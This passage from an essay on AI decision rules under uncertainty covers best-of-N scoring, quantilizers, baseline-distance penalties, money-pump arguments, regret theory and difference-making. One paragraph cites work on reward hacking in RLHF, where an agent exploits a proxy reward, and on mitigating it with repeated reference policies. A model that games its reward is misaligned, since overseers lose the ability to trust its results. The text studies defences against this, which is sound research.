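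In problems with right and wrong answers, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large sample is harmful when wrong answers have the heavier upper tail of scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this case. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers have normal scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Then 62 per cent of the answers that score above 1 are right, but only about 6 per cent of those that score above 4 are. As the sample grows, the highest score rises, and the chosen answer eventually becomes almost certain to be wrong.

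### The cost of staying close

All these methods depend on the baseline sometimes taking good actions. If the baseline takes the best action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000. A policy that always took that action would have a chi-squared divergence from the baseline of about a million, so its error bound would be 1,000 times ε. There is no error bound for ordering scans at the hospital that has never ordered one.

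In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the improvement lost to caution varied widely between tasks. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, and 11 per cent in pandemic control. In pandemic control, the penalty still did better than maximising the proxy, but it left the agent close to a poor baseline.

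Distance from the baseline is also only a rough guide to error. An engineer may accurately predict the strength of a new bridge from well-tested physics, while a familiar medical treatment may have effects that nobody has measured. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) penalises distance and separately discounts each option for its own uncertainty. If the agent's belief about an option's value is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the discounted value is μ − σ²/(2β). With β = 1, an option with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 has a discounted value of 1, so it ranks below an option with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which has a discounted value of 1.375. The agent can then go far from the baseline where it has good evidence, but it needs a reliable σ for options it has never tried.

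An agent can also move the reference policy as it improves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that restarting training several times, with the latest policy as the new reference, gave a significantly higher true reward than a single stage. In theory, *k* stages should lead to the same policy as one stage with a penalty *k* times weaker, so the paper attributes the difference to the training path. As with conservative policy iteration, repeated small steps can take the policy far from the original baseline. Three rounds of quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 can multiply the original hidden harm by 1,000 unless the agent checks the true results between rounds.

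### Measuring how far to go

A developer who can find out the true value of some options should test those the agent would choose at increasing distances from the baseline. They could sample from the top half of the baseline's options by predicted value, then the top tenth, then the top hundredth, and stop when true value no longer rises. In the example with traps, a developer needs about 300 random options from the baseline for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a trap, but only about 30 from the top tenth, because traps are ten times as common there.

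These tests would also show whether errors grow with distance or only with the agent's own uncertainty, which would help the developer choose between a distance penalty and shrinkage. The developer needs the whole distribution of errors, since an average can hide a heavy tail. Where true values are hard to obtain, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows how to estimate, from the scores alone, the risk of taking too many samples. Its theory assumes large samples and problems with checkable answers, and it leaves open how to tell when a real sample is large enough.

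Some harms are too serious to test for, and others appear only after many agents have acted. For the first kind, a developer may have to rely on the baseline's record and a limit on how far the agent can depart from it. If the baseline has caused no disaster in 1,000 independent uses, its true disaster rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could then cause a disaster in up to 3 per cent of uses.

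## May a choice depend on the baseline or the menu?

An agent's choice depends on its baseline if a rule limits how far it may depart from that baseline or allows only assured improvements on it. Expected utility maximization does not depend on a baseline, and its defenders think a coherent agent's choices should not either.

### The same options from different starting points

Suppose four agents face the four options introduced at the start, each with a different one as its current policy. They choose a single option by worst-case advantage, without lotteries. The table gives each option's smallest lead over the current policy:

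| Current policy | Original baseline | Small change | Safe | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 0 | 1 | −5 | −1 | Small change |
| Small change | −1 | 0 | −6 | −2 | Small change |
| Safe | −3 | −2 | 0 | −4 | Safe |
| Bold | −20 | −19 | −25 | 0 | Bold |

The agents have the same options and the same predictions but end up with three different policies. If the models are equally likely, these have expected utilities of 7, 5 and 15.5.

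The order in which options arrive can also matter. An agent whose current policy is worth 0 under both models would choose Safe from all four options, because Safe's smallest lead is 5. If Small change were offered first, the agent would take it and later refuse Safe.

Having more data about the current policy is a good reason to treat it differently. But suppose a hospital switched from Small change to Safe yesterday and has learned nothing since. Its predictions haven't changed, so if it now refuses to switch back, it must have another reason, such as the cost of switching or a special dislike of falling below the current standard. Expected utility can allow for either. Bewley's inertia assumption, which also favours whatever the agent is already doing, raises the same question.

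An agent that chooses by worst-case advantage can't return to an earlier policy, though, even if it updates its baseline after every change, because each change raises utility under every model.

### The axioms of expected utility

The coherence case for expected utility starts from four axioms about *prospects*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states them while asking whether advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility:

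- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the remaining probability goes to the same third prospect.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C were low enough, but not if it were high enough.

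An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. *Money-pump arguments* are meant to show why an agent should satisfy them. Each describes a series of offers, known to the agent in advance, that leads an agent violating an axiom to pay for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness, transitivity and independence this way.

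Worst-case advantage violates independence. Small change ranks above both Safe and Bold when advantage is measured from the original baseline. Under independence, replacing part of a lottery with a worse option makes the lottery worse, so any lottery between Safe and Bold should rank below Small change. But the best such lottery, worked out earlier, has an assured average gain of 1.90, compared with 1 for Small change.

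One of Gustafsson's money pumps can exploit this. Suppose the agent already owns the lottery, and someone offers to make the result binding for a fee of 0.5. If the agent refuses, it can exchange whatever it draws for Small change, and it would, because after the draw Safe has a worst-case advantage of −5 and Bold has one of −1. Refusing therefore leads to a gain of 1 from Small change, while paying leaves an assured average gain of 1.40. So the agent pays, although it could have kept the lottery for free by refusing both offers.

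The agent could avoid the fee by deciding in advance to keep whatever it draws. Gustafsson objects that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, and an agent that has drawn Safe can still reach Small change, which it prefers. This objection is weaker for a machine whose designers can bind it to a plan. Manski notes that people who program industrial robots and trading systems routinely commit them to choices in advance.

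*Ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, also conflicts with the axioms. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that such agents are open to money pumps under general conditions. Their argument doesn't assume that an agent expects to choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

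### Regret and cycles

Regret theory violates transitivity, as Loomes and Sugden acknowledge in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. An agent that follows the theory compares two options state by state and prefers *a* to *b* if

Σ *p*(*s*) Φ(*a*ₛ, *b*ₛ) > 0,

where *a*ₛ and *b*ₛ are the values of the options in state *s*. The function Φ is positive where *a* is better and negative where *b* is better. If it is simply the difference in utility, the agent maximises expected utility. In regret theory, large differences count more than proportionally, because people especially dislike missing out on a lot.

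Suppose Φ is the squared difference, with a minus sign where *b* is better, and there are three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

A is worse than B by 10 in two states and better by 20 in the third. The sum is (−100 − 100 + 400)/3, or about 67, so the agent prefers A to B. By the same calculation, it prefers B to C and C to A. Yet every option gives an equal chance of 10, 20 or 30, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between them.

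In the simplest money pump, the agent starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays 1 to trade B for A. It ends with A again, but 1 poorer. An agent that knows about all three offers can avoid this by working backwards. It would accept the last trade, so trading C for B would leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it makes only the first trade and pays nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give an argument that works against agents who plan like this. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the agent starts with A and can pay 1 immediately to keep it and end the trading. If it refuses, it can trade A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can trade A for C.

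At the last step, the agent would take C. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and the agent prefers B to C, so it would take B. Refusing to pay at the start means getting B, and the agent prefers A minus the fee to B. So it pays at once, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. At every step, the agent expects to make the choice that ends the trading, so the argument doesn't need to assume that it would still be rational after a mistake.

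Loomes and Sugden show that an agent following a more general version of their theory, which also covers choices among three or more options, can't cycle forever or lose all its money to a money pump. It could still pay one unnecessary fee. To avoid that, it could treat the whole series of choices as a single choice among A, A minus the fee, B and C, and reject A minus the fee because A is better in every state. But it must then be able to stick to its plan and refuse C at the last step, even though it prefers C to A when they are the only options.

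Manski gives an example in which apparently cyclic choices make a sensible plan. Under one set of conditions, a farmer earns 2 from a field of corn and loses 1 on a field of soy, and under another the two results are swapped. A fallow field always earns 0. The farmer can plant corn or soy in one field, soy or nothing in another, and corn or nothing in a third. Choosing corn, soy and nothing, in that order, looks like preferring corn to soy, soy to nothing and nothing to corn. But it earns 1 under either set of conditions, and only this plan and the opposite cycle guarantee a profit. If both sets of conditions are equally likely, planting all three fields would earn 1.5 on average, so the farmer gives up an average of 0.5 for a certain profit.

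People may rarely have the cyclic preferences that regret theory predicts. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) measured how strongly each participant responded to regret and used the results to design choices that should have produced cycles for that person. They found only a few cycles. This counts against regret theory as a description of behaviour, but doesn't show whether cyclic preferences are irrational.

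### Adding an option that nobody takes

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because adding an undesirable option can change which of the other options the agent chooses. Suppose the agent may also choose Extreme, which is worth −50 under model 1 and 40 under model 2:

| Option | Utility under model 1 | Utility under model 2 | Largest regret without Extreme | Largest regret with Extreme |
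|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 10 | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| Small change | 11 | 3 | 19 | 37 |
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 25 | 35 |
| Bold | 30 | 1 | 4 | 39 |
| Extreme | −50 | 40 | | 80 |

The agent chooses Bold from the first four options, where Safe ranks last by this rule, but chooses Safe from all five. Extreme has by far the largest regret, but adding it raises the best value under model 2 from 5 to 40, which adds 35 to every other option's regret under that model.

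Under the rules that Wedgwood and Robert propose, adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the other two, as in the earlier three-option examples. Worst-case advantage avoids this problem when the baseline stays fixed, because an option's score depends only on the option and the baseline.

Manski answers that Chernoff relied on intuition and never showed that minimax regret makes the agent worse off. In this example, however, the agent could do better with a lottery that gives Bold with probability 0.8 and Extreme with probability 0.2. The lottery is worth 14 on average under model 1 and 8.8 under model 2, while Safe is worth 5 under either. Allowing lotteries fixes this problem, because the minimax-regret choice is then a mix of Bold and Extreme, which lowers the largest average regret to about 26. But the ranking of options still depends on the menu.

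Sometimes an agent should change its choice because a new option provides information. Suppose a patient prefers a mild drug to surgery, and then the doctor also offers end-of-life care. The patient may reasonably switch to surgery, because the offer is evidence that the illness is more serious than it seemed. This switch is consistent with maximizing expected utility, since the patient's probabilities have changed.

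Information about which model is right can't explain the switch to Safe, because no probability of model 1 gives Safe higher expected utility than both Bold and Extreme. Safe beats Bold only if that probability is below about 0.14, and it beats Extreme only if the probability is above about 0.39.

Another defence is that missing out on 40 is part of the outcome. Taking Bold when Extreme was available would then have a different outcome from taking Bold when Extreme wasn't available. Gustafsson warns that without limits on such distinctions, any series of choices could count as consistent. He would treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it requires indifference to what one could have had. But someone who would be distressed by a missed gain does have a worse outcome, and expected utility can include that distress. Minimax regret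 counts the missed gain even if the agent would never know or care about it.

### Caution about the difference made

Comparing options with a baseline can also conflict with *stochastic dominance*, which extends dominance from states to probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

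Suppose the outcome depends on a fair coin:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Smallest lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| S | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| T | 2 | 11 | 6.5 | −8 |

S and T each have a one in two chance of giving 11. Otherwise S gives 1 and T gives 2, so T has the better distribution of outcomes. But an agent that is cautious about the difference it makes picks S, because S improves on the baseline by 1 however the coin lands. An agent that is cautious about the final outcome would pick T, because T's worst outcome is better. The conflict with stochastic dominance therefore comes from combining caution with a baseline, not from caution alone.

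*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that any aversion to risk in the difference one makes can lead an agent to prefer an option with a worse distribution of outcomes, provided that small changes in value never cause a sudden jump in preference. In the paper's example, doing nothing gives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, option A gives 20 and 10, and option B gives 10 and 20 + *x*. If *x* is positive, B has the best distribution. But A always makes a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of 0 or 20 + *x*. If *x* is 5 and the agent values a difference by its square root, A scores about 3.2 and B averages 2.5, so the agent chooses A.

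Greaves and colleagues apply this to charity. Some donors split their money between two charities because either might turn out to do no good. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of doing nothing, splitting reduces the chance of making no difference from 50 to 25 per cent. But if one charity does more good on average, splitting also gives up some expected good. Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to the risk of making no difference isn't pure benevolence, because a benevolent person cares how good the world is, whoever makes the difference. They don't claim that this aversion is always wrong, since a donor may want a meaningful life as well as a better world. Maximising the *expected* difference avoids the conflict with stochastic dominance, because subtracting the same baseline's expected value from every option doesn't change their ranking.

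Greaves and colleagues also describe two people who can each either save two lives for certain, while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If each harm is as bad as losing a tenth of a life, choosing the certain option twice does 3.8 lives' worth of good, and gambling twice does 4. Two people who want to limit the risk in their own contributions may both choose the certain option, even though they know that the result is worse than if both gambled.

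A single agent with several decisions can make the same mistake. Suppose a change at one clinic would gain 3 under model 1 and lose 1 under model 2, while a change at another would lose 1 under model 1 and gain 3 under model 2. An agent that judges each clinic separately by worst-case advantage rejects both changes, even though making both would gain 2 under either model. The agent can avoid this mistake by applying the rule to the two clinics together, but then it has to know which decisions to group.

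*Better difference-making views* proposes a repair that compares outcomes by rank instead of by state. In the coin example, the outcomes from worst to best are 0 and 10 for the baseline, 1 and 11 for S, and 2 and 11 for T. S exceeds the baseline by 1 at both ranks, while T exceeds it by 2 at the lower rank and 1 at the higher, so the agent picks T. The proposal also stops treating inaction as the only point of comparison, but in most versions the ranking of two options can then depend on whether a third is available.

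The coin example also has a good reply. A fair coin has known probabilities, whereas the cautious rules are meant for agents that don't know how likely each model is. Suppose heads and tails are instead two models, and the first has probability *q*. T has the better distribution of outcomes if *q* is at most ½, but S has higher expected utility if *q* is above 10/19, or about 0.53. An agent that can't tell which of these ranges *q* is in can't say that T is better. Manski would reject an option as stochastically dominated only if another option dominates it under every probability distribution that the agent considers possible.

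Greaves and colleagues accept that ambiguity aversion may satisfy stochastic dominance when probabilities are unclear, but they show that it can still lead people to a worse collective result. In their example, two people bet on opposite colours, using the urns described earlier. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10.5 with the unknown one. If both use the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they are certain to save 10 lives with the known urn or 10.5 with the unknown one. They may both choose the known urn anyway, because each dislikes ambiguity in their own contribution.

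The clinic example doesn't depend on probabilities either. It is therefore a more serious objection to worst-case advantage than the coin example.

### How much does avoiding sure losses prove?

Even if agents should avoid all money pumps, this wouldn't justify every axiom of expected utility. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents who violate the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of some terrible outcome. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent, 1 per cent or even 0.01 per cent chance of it. The agent gets a lower risk in return, so the payment isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may seem excessive when the chance is tiny.

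Bales also doubts that being immune to money pumps is worth much in practice. To exploit an agent, someone has to know its preferences and be able to make the right offers. Most people who lose money to others do so for different reasons, such as false information or weak bargaining power. Company boards that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences, yet many survive in competitive markets. The work of making an agent's preferences consistent could also be spent on improving its predictions. These are good reasons not to worry much about the lottery and its unusual fee, but they are weaker in the clinic example, where the agent loses without anyone exploiting it.

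Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, argue in an Effective Altruism Forum post that the requirement to avoid sure losses also gives little guidance on *how* to decide. At most, an agent must act as if it had some set of probabilities and utilities. It needn't calculate expected utility, and the probabilities that fit its choices may not match its actual beliefs. In the four-option table, Safe and Bold each have the highest expected utility for some probabilities of model 1, so the requirement doesn't favor either. It does count against Small change if lotteries are available, because the lottery between Safe and Bold is better on average under both models.

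Their alternative, Dynamic Strong Maximality, identifies the plans permissible for an agent with a range of probabilities. The agent can follow any of these plans and avoid sure losses, using minimax regret or another rule to choose among them. Manski likewise recommends removing dominated options before applying any further rule. Limiting comparative rules to this role avoids several of the problems above if the agent considers lotteries and whole plans from the start. This approach doesn't conflict with Elga and Gustafsson's argument, which is about preferring known odds, because an agent can have a range of probabilities without that preference.

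Manski goes further and rejects consistency across hypothetical choices as a standard. The farmer wants a good result from the crops actually available, and gains nothing from a rule that would also have chosen consistently from a different menu. On this view, it doesn't matter that a hospital would have chosen differently with another baseline, because it has only one. This argument seems right for a single decision but weaker for an agent that makes many, because the agent actually faces the other choices and their results add up. By Manski's own standard, the agent in the clinic example should consider both decisions together.

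### Questions of value and questions of fact

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. A hospital could check whether patients tend to be sicker when doctors offer a particular treatment, which would mean that the menu carries information about the patient. An agent could check how often it has rejected changes that together would have been a sure improvement. We can work out mathematically whether an agent following a given rule would pay an unnecessary fee in a given series of offers, once we know whether the agent can bind itself to a plan.

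Other disputes are about values. Data can't settle whether a hospital should treat falling 1 below its current standard as worse than missing a gain of 20, or whether a donor should care about making a difference personally. A good record also can't settle which rule to use without further assumptions. Clifton and his co-author point out that past success is a guide to the future only if the same causes still operate, and that the agent needs some reason besides that success to believe they do.

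An agent can test which kind of dispute it is in by asking what it would do with better evidence. Suppose the hospital learned that the two models were equally likely. Bold would then be better than Small change by 8.5 on average. If the hospital still chose Small change, its reason would have to be a view about harm or risk, because it would no longer be unsure of the probabilities.
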